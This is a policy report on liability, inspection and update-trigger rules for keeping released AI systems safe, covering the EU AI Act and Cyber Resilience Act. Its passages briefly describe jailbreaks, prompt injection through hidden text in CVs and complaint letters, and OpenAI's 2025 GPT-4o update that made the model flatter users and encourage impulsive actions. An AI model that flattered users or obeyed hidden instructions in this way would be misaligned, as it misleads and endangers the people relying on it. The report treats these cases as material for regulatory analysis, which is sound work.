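# Liability and inspection rules for keeping released AI systems safe and up to date

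## Why released AI systems need upkeep and why it is neglected

People use AI systems for months or years after the developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, has finished building them. A system that was acceptably safe at release can become less safe over that time. The usual remedy is a safety update, a change made after release to the model or the system around it to reduce the risk of harm. Liability rules determine who pays when a missing update leads to injury or loss. Under inspection rules, someone examines the system while it is in use. Governments have long applied both kinds of rules to boilers, cars and aircraft, and are now working out how far either suits AI.

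The case for liability and inspection rules rests on the claims that released AI needs upkeep and that people will do too little of it without legal pressure. Support for the first claim comes from AI itself, while support for the second comes mostly from floods, water pipes, school buildings and smart cameras, where researchers have studied neglect for longer.

### What a developer releases

A released system is built around its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Most products also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything, and many have tools, such as web search, a program that runs code, or access to a mailbox. Safeguards are any measures that limit harmful behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, developers layer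 them by training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and tracking what happens after release. Refusal training changes the weights, but filters are separate, so a developer can replace them without changing the model.

Often a second organisation, the deployer, uses the model in its own product or work, and it may write the system prompt and pick the tools. Both organisations can therefore change how the system behaves, and neither may know everything the other has done.

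How easily a released AI system can be repaired depends on how people access it. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, so the developer can easily repair it for all users at once. The developer can also make silent updates, which materially affect the model's behaviour without any public disclosure. Customers whose software depends on consistent answers may prefer a pinned version, a fixed version of the model that they choose to keep using. Pinning protects them from unexpected changes but can also keep them on a version with a known weakness.

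An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer can publish a better version but can no longer change or withdraw existing copies, and a user with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability in November 2025. A manufacturer can also build a model into a device such as a car or a camera. A fix then reaches every unit only if the manufacturer still sends updates, which is why laws set support periods, and if owners let the updates install.

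### How an unchanged model becomes less safe

An untouched copy of a model's weights will behave the same way in five years as it does today, given the same inputs, but everything around it will change.

Released AI systems need upkeep partly because attackers learn. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after a report of a jailbreak, a way round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the order required the company to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, for everybody. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the fix was a newly trained filter, which blocks the jailbreak requests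 but also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. The discovery of the jailbreak had made the system less safe even though the model itself had not changed. Ordinary users could notice the extra rejections, but most would never see the filter's benefit.

That case drew a government order, but weaknesses are common and many get no such attention. The *International AI Safety Report* cites tests in which skilled attackers got past safeguards about half of the time when given 10 attempts. If attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success, and an attacker with 50 attempts would get through about 97% of the time. The 7% and 97% figures are only illustrative, because real attackers learn from failures and some requests may never work. But since attackers can keep trying, a safeguard that stops the great majority of attempts can still need constant attention.

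Connecting a model to tools can make it more dangerous even without any new attack. For example, a firm might use a model to draft replies to customer complaints, with a clerk reading every draft, and a year later connect the same model to its refund system. The weights are identical, but a mistake that once took the clerk ten seconds to fix can now move money. The connection also makes prompt injection more harmful. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a complaint letter. The same letter could have arrived in the first year, but the model could not have issued a refund then. Success rates for prompt injection have fallen over time, according to the same international review, but they don't measure how much damage the remaining successes do, which depends on what the model can reach.

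People also put models to uses that nobody tested. Suppose a developer tests a homework helper on algebra and essays, and parents begin asking it how much fever medicine to give a small child. Even excellent test results would not show whether its advice on doses is correct. The system is now being used outside the conditions under which it was judged safe, although nothing has broken and nobody has attacked it.

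Who finds out about a problem differs from case to case. A developer will often hear about a new attack because researchers report it. The deployer knows about the refund system but may never mention it. Parents with a sick child report nothing to anyone. For downloaded weights, there may be no one collecting reports. So a duty to fix known problems does little unless somebody also has a duty to look for them.

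### What voters reward

When an update works, the attack fails or never comes, and no one can point to the accident it prevented. The developer, however, has to pay its engineers now. Buyers cannot tell a maintained product from a neglected one, so they have no reason to pay more for the maintained one.

Which legal rules are needed depends on whether upkeep is neglected only because people don't see it. If people would reward upkeep once they could see it, publicity and labels might be enough. Otherwise, someone has to compel it. The best evidence on voters comes from natural disasters, because a government can spend money before or after a flood, and floods happen regardless of who is president.

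Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how votes in US counties moved with federal disaster spending over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. For each, they estimated the change in a county's vote for the president's party, comparing the county with itself at other elections and controlling for national swings, storm damage and the party's previous vote there. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

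Yet preparedness was the better investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less damage in the following cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so an extra dollar saved about $7.37 within a single cycle. Counting later cycles, with 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation, brings the total to about $15. This is an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to return somewhat less. Even so, the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

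Healy and Malhotra's tests suggest that low visibility is not why voters ignore disaster preparedness. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term, for which a president could plainly claim credit, earned no more votes than others, and neither did unusually large ones. Direct relief payments to individuals won votes, but relief for collective purposes did not, even though it included grants to local governments for highly visible work such as clearing debris. If voters mainly reward direct payments, publicity will do less for the upkeep of AI systems than one might hope, since a safety update does not give voters money. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage, though, so they could not test whether news reports would have changed the result.

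The political scientist Michael Bechtel attributes opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages, and found that lack of experience with disasters was not the cause (covered in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending*, 2021). *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief from the climate research group 2035 Initiative, puts part of the blame on legislators, who assume that the public cares more about relief and spend accordingly.

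Mullin and Hansen (2023), in *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure*, tested that belief directly on 657 elected city and county officials. Each official read that a consultant had advised replacing old water pipes after recent breaks, and that the work would raise the average household's water rates by one-third. Just over half also read that the local newspaper had featured the breaks prominently. All the officials therefore knew about the problem, and only the public's knowledge of it varied. Among officials who had faced an opponent at their last election, the news coverage raised predicted support for the project from 0.44 (leaning against) to 0.57 (leaning in favour) on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all officials the gain was 0.06, just short of statistical significance.

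Perhaps more telling, among officials who read nothing about a newspaper, those who had won contested seats supported the repair less than those who had run unopposed, as one would expect if they feared the voters' reaction to higher bills. The story was hypothetical, and Mullin and Hansen could not randomly assign who faced an opponent, so contested officials may differ in other ways. Still, the result is a problem for anyone writing AI rules. A report that goes privately to the responsible person may change nothing, because that person can know the pipes are failing and still not repair them.

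News coverage can also increase voters' support for upkeep. In *Local News Reporting and Mass Attitudes on Infrastructure Investment*, Trexler and Mullin (2024) showed 3,310 US adults a mock article about an ageing dam or sewer in a fictitious city. A repair bond would cost the average homeowner $40 a year; the mayor opposed it and a challenger supported it. Some participants read a short bulletin about the coming vote, while others read a fuller article reporting that city leaders had ignored repeated warnings, linking the issue to an actual failure, or doing both. The fuller articles raised support for the spending and made readers more willing to vote against leaders who had neglected the repairs. The two kinds of detail worked about equally well. The experiment measured only hypothetical choices, since no participant would pay the $40, and coverage like the fuller articles requires someone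 to investigate the neglect first.

Actual budgets look worse than survey answers. *Fiscal and political determinants of local government maintenance* (2023) covers Norwegian municipal buildings from 2008 to 2017, with schools making up nearly half the floor area. The engineering norm there is to spend NOK 110 to 145 per square metre on maintenance each year (NOK 110 is roughly €12). Average spending was below NOK 110 in all ten years, and on average only 16% of municipalities reached that level.

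The economists behind that study have a simple model of why. A council cares about services now, g₁, and services later, g₂, and maximises

U = u(g₁) + δu(g₂),

where δ is below 1 and shrinks as the council becomes more short-sighted. Services now equal current spending. Services later depend on spending at that time, c₂, and on maintenance in the first period, m, so that g₂ = f(c₂, m). An efficient council maintains its buildings up to the point where one more krone of maintenance now would add as much to later services as that krone plus interest would if the council saved it and spent it later. A lower δ means that the council plans for fewer services later, and so it also maintains less now. In the model maintenance and the budget deficit move in opposite directions when short-sightedness changes, so skipping repairs amounts to borrowing. The same could be said of a developer that puts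 off safety updates, except that other people may end up repaying the loan.

The data only partly support the political half of the explanation. Councils split among more parties, which the economists take as a sign of short-sightedness, spent a smaller share of their budgets on maintenance. But the effect loses statistical significance under some sets of controls and disappears when the measure is spending per square metre. The effect of money was about three times as large. A grant from 2009 is more useful to a rule-maker than either result, because it raised spending without creating a lasting habit. The central government gave it to municipalities for extra maintenance only. Average spending rose from NOK 75 to NOK 105 per square metre, nearly up to the norm, then dropped to 81 in 2010 after the grant ended and later settled in the 60s.

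However, there is evidence that voters do reward public works. *Paving the road to re-election* (Boudot-Reddy and Butler, 2024) studied a programme that brought paved roads to nearly 200,000 Indian villages between 2000 and 2014. The guidelines gave priority to villages above 1,000 and then 500 inhabitants, so villages just over a threshold were 22 percentage points more likely to have a road by the 2014 election than similar villages just under it. Using that gap, the paper estimates that a new road added 7.3 percentage points to the vote share of the alliance that had carried out the programme. Roads from the previous electoral term still earned votes. The gain appeared only where the sitting candidate stood again.

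This contradicts the claim that voters always ignore long-lived public investment. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that only personal payments win votes, since a road is a collective benefit. But it does not show that voters reward maintenance, because a village that gets its first road can see what it gained, while a village whose road is kept in repair sees the same road as before. The Indian evidence is also mixed. Boudot-Reddy and Butler report that Goyal's 2024 study of whole constituencies found no electoral gain from the same programme. Goyal's averages include villages where the programme only upgraded existing roads. Voters may not have noticed those upgrades, but averaging over many villages that got nothing could produce the same result.

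### Whether buyers pay for updates they can see

Buyers, unlike voters, can be given the missing information on a product's packaging. *Security Update Labels* (Morgner, Mai and colleagues, 2019) starts from the economists' "market for lemons", in which people will not pay extra for a quality they cannot measure. The paper adds that even the manufacturer may not know how secure its product is, and therefore proposes a label that does not require measuring security. The label would state the date until which the manufacturer guarantees security updates and the number of days within which it will fix a reported flaw, or that it makes no such promise.

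They tested the idea on more than 1,400 people with conjoint analysis, in which respondents repeatedly choose among fictitious products and researchers work out how much each feature drove the choices. For a product that people saw as a security risk, the guaranteed update period accounted for 31% of the choice, at least twice as much as any other feature, compared with 20% for a product that seemed low-risk. Respondents also preferred a fix within 10 days to one within 30. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) describes a smaller American experiment in which 180 consumers chose between discounts, such as $15 off a smart speaker with automatic security updates or $35 off one without. The participants would pay up to 50% more for devices with reassuring labels.

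Those are choices on a screen rather than actual purchases. In *IoT Market Dynamics*, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024) matched almost four years of sales figures from a leading Dutch online retailer with a consumer association's expert ratings of cameras, printers, speakers and watches. After allowing for price and other factors, they found that devices whose product pages gave complete information on how long updates would last sold 69% more. Better security ratings also went with higher sales, though less so among expensive devices. Vetrivel and colleagues do not claim a causal link, and firms that state a support date may be better at selling things generally.

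Their other findings are less encouraging about labels as a remedy. Shoppers' star ratings showed no correlation with the experts' security ratings, so using a device does not seem to teach people whether it is secure. And although the Dutch government had required update information on shop pages since 2020, only 4.3% of the product links had complete information on both shops that the researchers checked. So people seem willing to act on the information, but sellers mostly do not give it in full, even where the state requires it.

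For AI, a further problem with labels is that a date on a box guarantees updates but not their quality, and a developer can keep the promise with a filter that skilled attackers bypass within a week. Labels also inform only buyers. The owner of an insecure camera may notice nothing when attackers use it to flood someone else's website with traffic, and a person defrauded with the help of a jailbroken model may never have been its customer. The law has three main ways to protect such victims. Liability makes a firm pay for harm that a missing update would have prevented, so putting off the work no longer saves it money. Inspection sends someone with access and expertise to find neglect that voters and buyers cannot see. A legal duty to maintain requires a named organisation to keep monitoring and fixing a system before anyone is harmed.

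## Deciding when a safety update is due

A duty to keep an AI system safe has little force unless it specifies when the developer must act. If the rule is only "maintain the system", the developer decides whether it has fallen behind, and others dispute that judgment after an accident. A workable rule names a trigger, an event that obliges the developer to act, and outsiders need a way to check whether that event has happened.

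Suppose a company sells an assistant that ranks job applicants for employers and runs on another company's hosted model. A lawmaker could require action on a fixed date, when someone finds a new failure, when the model gains a capability, when its behaviour drifts, or when the company changes a component such as a filter. A newly found failure calls for a fix, while a gain in capability calls for new tests to see whether a fix is needed.

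### Five triggers and how companies can evade them

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to check, because anyone can see whether the company filed its review by 1 March. The EU's AI Act already sets time limits in Article 44. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's text after the July 2026 changes. Certificates from outside assessors last at most five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, and at most four years for a list of sensitive uses. Renewal requires a reassessment. But in seven of the eight areas on that list, including recruitment, companies assess their own systems and receive no certificate, so the job-applicant assistant would have nothing to renew. Fixed dates also let a company pass its review in March, learn of a flaw in April and wait eleven months to act, or meet an update deadline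 with an update that changes nothing important. The right time between reviews depends on how inspections work, which a later section covers.

A newly found failure is more closely connected to harm, and it is the only event on the list, apart from a date, that can occur without any change to the system. For example, applicants might discover that a line of white text in a CV, invisible to a human reader, moves them to the top of the ranking. The assistant has not changed, so tests of its capabilities and behaviour would give the same results as last year, but it now needs a fix. The company can evade this trigger by not looking for failures, or by calling the white text misuse by applicants rather than a fault in its product. It can also block only the exact sentence reported, so that rewordings still work. If reports go only to the company, no outsider knows when it learned of the problem,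 so the deadline for a fix should run from a dated report that somebody else also holds.

Capability matters because a model that can do more can also do more harm, and safety tests on the weaker version no longer show how safe it is. A developer can try to avoid the trigger by testing the model without the tools that customers will connect to it, or by spreading one large gain over several releases, each just below the threshold. Measuring gains from the last full evaluation, rather than from the last release, addresses the splitting of gains but not the testing without tools.

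If the company's terms allow it, outsiders can check for drift by sending the same few thousand prompts every month and comparing the answers. The test is cheap, but it only measures how much the answers change, and a large change may be harmless, such as when the assistant starts giving shorter reasons for its rankings. A company that knows the prompts can also keep its answers to them steady while its other answers change.

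A component trigger needs no threshold, since engineers know when they have replaced a filter or rewritten a system prompt. Outsiders usually can't see these changes, so they depend on the company's log, and even an honest log can be too long to use. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that disclosing every change would overload users, such as a clinician who has access to update notes but no time to read them during acute care. It proposes that companies notify each group of users only of changes large enough to affect how far that group should rely on the system. This would make the notices more useful, but somebody, probably the company, would have to decide which changes are large enough.

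### What outsiders can see today

Anyone enforcing a rule about capability, drift or components must be able to tell one version of a system from another. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, tested how far that is possible with public information. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions. Most questions concern version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and whether published safety evaluations refer to the version in use. They also asked four questions about seven hosts, which run other developers' models for customers (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

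The nine developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Cohere and AI21 could earn only 35 points because they have no comparable chatbot, so two questions did not apply to them. Adjusting for this raises the average to about 45%. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, and Fireworks AI scored two.

More importantly, Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies had a complete chain of custody, their term for the link between a published safety evaluation and the model that customers actually use. A complete chain requires that the evaluation name an exact version, that customers be able to reach that version through the API (the interface other software uses to access the model), and that the report give enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests. Seven of the companies publish numerical safety results,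 so the gap does not come from a lack of testing. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can select "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report does not state which dated version produced the scores.

Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated. Abraham and Bucknall count that as partial because some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest results across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Even with a precise name, a customer has to take the company's word that the model answering is the one in the report and runs with the same system prompt and filters.

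A model can also change while its name stays the same. All nine companies use dated or numbered versions, but many also offer a general name that always points to the current version. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Eight of the nine keep a public change log, mostly for launches and prices, and only two point out changes that matter for safety. None of the seven companies with a chatbot discloses which exact version the chatbot runs.

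A rule that obliges "the developer" to update "the model" has to specify whether it covers copies hosted by other companies. Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not have, so the same model can refuse different requests on the two services. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

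All of this seems technically avoidable. Replicate labels each version with a hash, a code computed from the content, so altered content gets a new code and customers can still request the old version by its code. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Contracts are a further obstacle, because six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be used to stop it. Cohere, which came second on points, has one of the most explicit bans. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors. Without something like it, an outside drift test could breach the contract that gives the tester access to the model.

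One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. The scores used only public evidence, so a zero means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public proof, and the company may still keep excellent internal records. Meta's hosted API was partly behind a waiting list during the study, which may have lowered its score. For these reasons, I would treat the ranking as approximate.

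The lack of a link between evaluations and deployed models is a firmer finding because it rests on yes-or-no questions and the researchers looked for counterexamples to every zero.

### The three-part trigger

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace phrases such as "material change" in existing rules with three triggers, each tied to its own duty.

- **Capability:** a change that moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, markedly alters how often the model refuses a fixed set of unsafe requests, or gives it a dangerous ability it lacked. The developer must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
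- **Drift:** a measurable shift in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts, beyond a calibrated threshold. The developer must then update its documentation.
- **Component:** a change to the system prompt, filters, tools, document search, the routing of requests between models, the computing budget or the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into units for the model). The developer must then log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

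Matching the duty to the event limits the work required, since a reworded system prompt requires a log entry rather than months of testing. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and accept that developers may tune models to the reference tests. Changing the tests regularly, or letting qualified outsiders run secret ones, would make that harder but not impossible. The proposal fits hosted models better than open-weight ones.

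The proposal's three triggers all depend on a change to the system, so the white text in the CVs would set off none of them. A customer on a pinned version could go for years without a trigger while attackers learned to beat that version. A law based on this proposal would still need a trigger for failures, and probably a fixed date for cases where nobody reports anything.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

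The AI Act uses a single, broader trigger, which it calls a substantial modification. Before a high-risk system is sold, a conformity assessment checks that it meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider's original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment, even if the current deployer keeps using the system. For systems that continue to learn, the same article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. European product liability law uses the term for its own purposes, which are discussed later.

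These duties will apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives examples of changes to a recruitment system. An employer retrains it on the past twelve months of applications, changes the scoring weights in the settings menu, or receives an update in which the vendor has replaced the underlying model with a newer one. Any of these could change how the system treats different groups of applicants, and the definition doesn't settle which of them count. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition, but his examples are hard to dismiss.

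Companies can also get round the rule by foreseeing more changes in the original assessment, which leaves fewer that can later count as unforeseen. Many small updates, none substantial alone, can add up to a very different system. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office could consider checking their combined effect periodically, though he notes the extra cost. He also recommends listing which changes do and do not count as substantial, following the method of draft guidance under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The test in that guidance is whether a software update opens new ways to attack a product or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

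The definition is vaguest for general-purpose systems, because they usually have no original assessment to compare against. If a company builds a recruiting tool on top of a chat assistant, it has clearly changed the purpose, and the Act makes it the provider of a high-risk system. But if the company gives all its staff the same assistant, and the personnel department gradually moves from summarising CVs to comparing candidates with it, no one has decided to deploy a recruitment system, and it is hard to say when the company began using one. An assistant that plans and uses tools might even start comparing candidates as part of a larger task, without any person choosing that use.

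The European Commission applies a different test to the underlying models than to the systems built on them. Any change the original developer makes to its model after the main training run, including fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), counts as part of the same model's life rather than creating a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Another company that modifies the model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Freshfields reports that if that company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for the most powerful models becomes one-third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

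Compute is easier to measure than risk but is a poor proxy for it. A new filter, system prompt or tool uses no training compute, and the original developer never meets the threshold, however many changes it makes. That developer may still have continuing duties. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that they should evaluate a model throughout its life and keep checking whether their safeguards work. But the chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, not the systems around them, where many of the changes described in *Silent Updates* happen.

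### Approving changes in advance

If every change leads to a new assessment, fixes become slow and expensive, and a company may prefer to leave a known weakness alone. The US Food and Drug Administration addresses this problem for medical devices that use machine learning with the predetermined change control plan. As Ferrario and Hatherley describe it, the manufacturer specifies which changes it expects to make and the methods and controls that will keep the device safe and effective when it makes them. The regulator considers the plan in advance, so the manufacturer can make changes within the plan's limits without a new approval each time, while it monitors how the device performs in use.

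For example, the plan for a program that marks possible fractures on X-rays might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, provided that the new version still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set and does no worse on children. A retrained version that passes can be released at once. A version that also looks for tumours falls outside the plan and needs its own review.

An approved plan for future changes lets an inspector check whether a change was on the plan's list and whether it passed the test. The AI Act makes a similar allowance for foreseen changes, but providers in most of the areas it lists assess themselves, so no outsider agrees to the limits first.

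A plan can prepare for attacks that nobody has thought of by approving a kind of response, such as blocking new forms of hidden text immediately as long as the filter rejects fewer than 1% of ordinary CVs. The Claude Fable 5 filter showed why the limit on false rejections matters.

Plans also tend to cover one product at a time. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and separate systems use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and set alarm levels on the ward. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. The other systems now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on, and the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them. The plan would need to require the maker to notify whoever depends on the scores.

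### An update that made the system worse

Updates can themselves cause harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

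The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. It later said this was the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the sycophantic behaviour clearly contradicted the company's published specification for its models.

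OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt late that night as a quick remedy and began restoring the earlier version of the model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the original update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

A change control plan that approved each change separately would have let this update through. The combined update needs its own test, covering the behaviour that could go wrong as well as the behaviour it is meant to improve. A drift trigger would have helped only if its prompts included people seeking emotional support or approval for a bad idea. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, but tests for it remain immature. In July 2026, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still listed better ways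 to prevent and measure sycophancy, along with gradual releases modelled on clinical trials.

Notice of an urgent safety update should come after the change. If the law had required a week's notice before any change to a system prompt, OpenAI could not have used the quick remedy, and users would have had the faulty version with no mitigation for another day or two, until the rollback finished. The rollback also needed an earlier version to return to, so a rule could require developers to keep the previous version ready to restore.

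### Sorting five changes

The maker of the assistant that ranks job applicants might plan five changes. The first adds a filter against hidden text in CVs. The second rewrites the system prompt so that the assistant gives shorter reasons. The third compresses the model's weights by storing them less precisely, so that the model costs less to run. The fourth adds a tool that emails rejections to applicants without waiting for a person. The fifth retrains the model on last year's applications. The table gives the likely result under each trigger except the fixed date, because a yearly review would cover all five changes, but up to a year late.

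| Change | Newly found failure | Capability | Drift | Component | Substantial modification (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New filter | Yes, this is the fix | Only if refusals change markedly | Only if it rejects CVs in the test set | Yes | Probably not |
| New system prompt | No | Unlikely | Probably | Yes | Unclear, since employers may find rankings harder to check |
| Compressed weights | No | Only if refusals change markedly | Only if answers shift noticeably | Not on the list | Only if accuracy or robustness suffers |
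| New tool | No | Yes, if the tests include the tool | Possibly not, since the rankings stay the same | Yes | Probably, since a person no longer checks |
| Retraining | No | Only if tests show a gain | Probably | Not on the list | Depends on what the first assessment foresaw |

The three-part proposal has a gap for compressed weights. Abraham and Bucknall class compression as a change to the model, but their list of components covers only the parts around the model. A compression that stayed under the capability and drift thresholds would therefore need no notice, even though they criticise hosts for keeping such details private. Adding the weights to the list would close the gap and require only a log entry.

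Article 3(23) of the AI Act refers to changes that affect compliance but does not specify that they must worsen it, so a cautious lawyer might advise a new assessment even for a filter that only improves security. Guidance exempting tested safety fixes from reassessment would remove one reason to delay them.

The email tool probably adds the most risk, as the refund system did for the model that answered complaints. A drift test could miss that risk completely, because the assistant would rank every applicant as before. The maker would have to test the assistant with the tool connected and count the rejections that a person would have stopped.

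## Setting who must maintain a system, for how long and to what standard

A trigger achieves little unless a named party has to respond to it. The law must also set how long that party's duty lasts and how good the upkeep must be. The most detailed rules so far come from cybersecurity. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require manufacturers of connected hardware and software to keep fixing security flaws after sale. The Act uses door locks, toys and baby monitors as examples and fits AI awkwardly in places, but anyone drafting an AI rule will face the same choices.

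### Who can still change the system

The duty to maintain an AI system could fall on the developer, a company that hosts the model, a company that fine-tunes it, the deployer or the user. It is sensible to start with whoever can still change the system, since a duty on anyone else may lead to a warning but no repair.

| Form of release | Who can still change it | Duty that follows |
|---|---|---|
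| Hosted model | The developer, for all users; the deployer, for its own prompt and tools | Each maintains what it controls |
| Pinned version | The developer can replace filters; the deployer can move to a newer version | The developer keeps filters current and sets an end date; the deployer moves by then |
| Model on another company's cloud | The host, using versions that the developer supplies | The developer supplies fixes; the host installs them by a deadline |
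| Model inside a device | The manufacturer, if the owner lets updates install | The manufacturer sends updates that install by default |
| Fine-tuned model | The company that fine-tuned it, if it still runs the model | That company retests and repairs its version |
| Downloaded open-weight copy | Whoever runs the copy | Commercial users replace it; the developer publishes fixes and warnings |

When a customer pins a model version, the developer and the customer share the duty to maintain it. Suppose the maker of the tool that ranks job applicants has pinned its model, and applicants learn to trick it with white text. The developer can put a new filter in front of the pinned version without changing the weights, so its promise to keep the model unchanged does not excuse leaving the flaw in place. If only retraining will help, the developer cannot both keep that promise and fix the flaw, so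 it has to offer a newer version and set a date for retiring the old one. The toolmaker then has to test the new version and switch to it.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar rule for ordinary software. According to Springlex's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers*, a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version may fix only the newest one, provided that users of older versions can move to it free of charge and without extra costs to adapt the hardware and software around it. For a pinned model, the largest cost is usually retesting every prompt that relied on the old answers. The Act's wording does not clearly cover that cost, so an AI rule should settle who pays it.

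Assigning maintenance duties to whoever can still change a system has two weaknesses. It rewards developers for giving up control, because publishing the weights would end most of their duties. The party that can change the system may also not know how to maintain it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies modifying other developers' models may lack the access or information to find the risks they have created, while the original developer cannot predict every modification. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on its customer emails might unintentionally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and never test for this.

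Williams and colleagues compare regulating modifiers directly, making original developers guard against modification, and relying on existing liability law and voluntary guidance. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, so direct regulation could burden thousands of harmless projects. Rules for original developers apply to fewer, richer firms, but leave the regulator unable to step in when a developer's precautions fail. They recommend guidance now, duties on original developers to limit the risks of modification, and targeted duties on modifiers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. For upkeep, this suggests a modifier should repair its own version, and the original developer has to pass on what it learns about new attacks.

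Under the Cyber Resilience Act, whoever markets a product under its own name is the manufacturer and must handle flaws in all its components, including those it bought. The law firm CMS concludes that a business that builds an AI model into its own product is a manufacturer, whether it uses a commercial API or a free download. If the business finds a flaw in the model, Article 13 requires it both to tell whoever maintains the model and to deal with the flaw itself. If it can't retrain the model, it can filter inputs, disconnect a tool or switch suppliers.

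Making the manufacturer responsible gives the victim and the regulator one party to pursue. The manufacturer then bears the cost even when a supplier caused the problem, so it will need contracts that oblige the supplier to send fixes and warnings. A large developer may refuse to accept these terms from a small customer. Lawmakers could avoid that negotiation by giving everyone who builds on a model a legal right to security information from its developer.

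Fine-tuning can also make a company a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. CMS calls it a strong indicator of a substantial modification, whereas the Commission's compute threshold for the AI Act would exempt nearly all fine-tuners. CMS may be reading the Cyber Resilience Act too broadly. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission considers, in its July 2026 guidance, whether a software update changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risk or affects compliance. Training a model to write in a bakery's cheerful tone might do none of these. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that a modifier whose change does not affect the security of the whole product is responsible only for the part it changed. That limit is hard to apply to a model, because fine-tuning alters weights that the model uses for everything.

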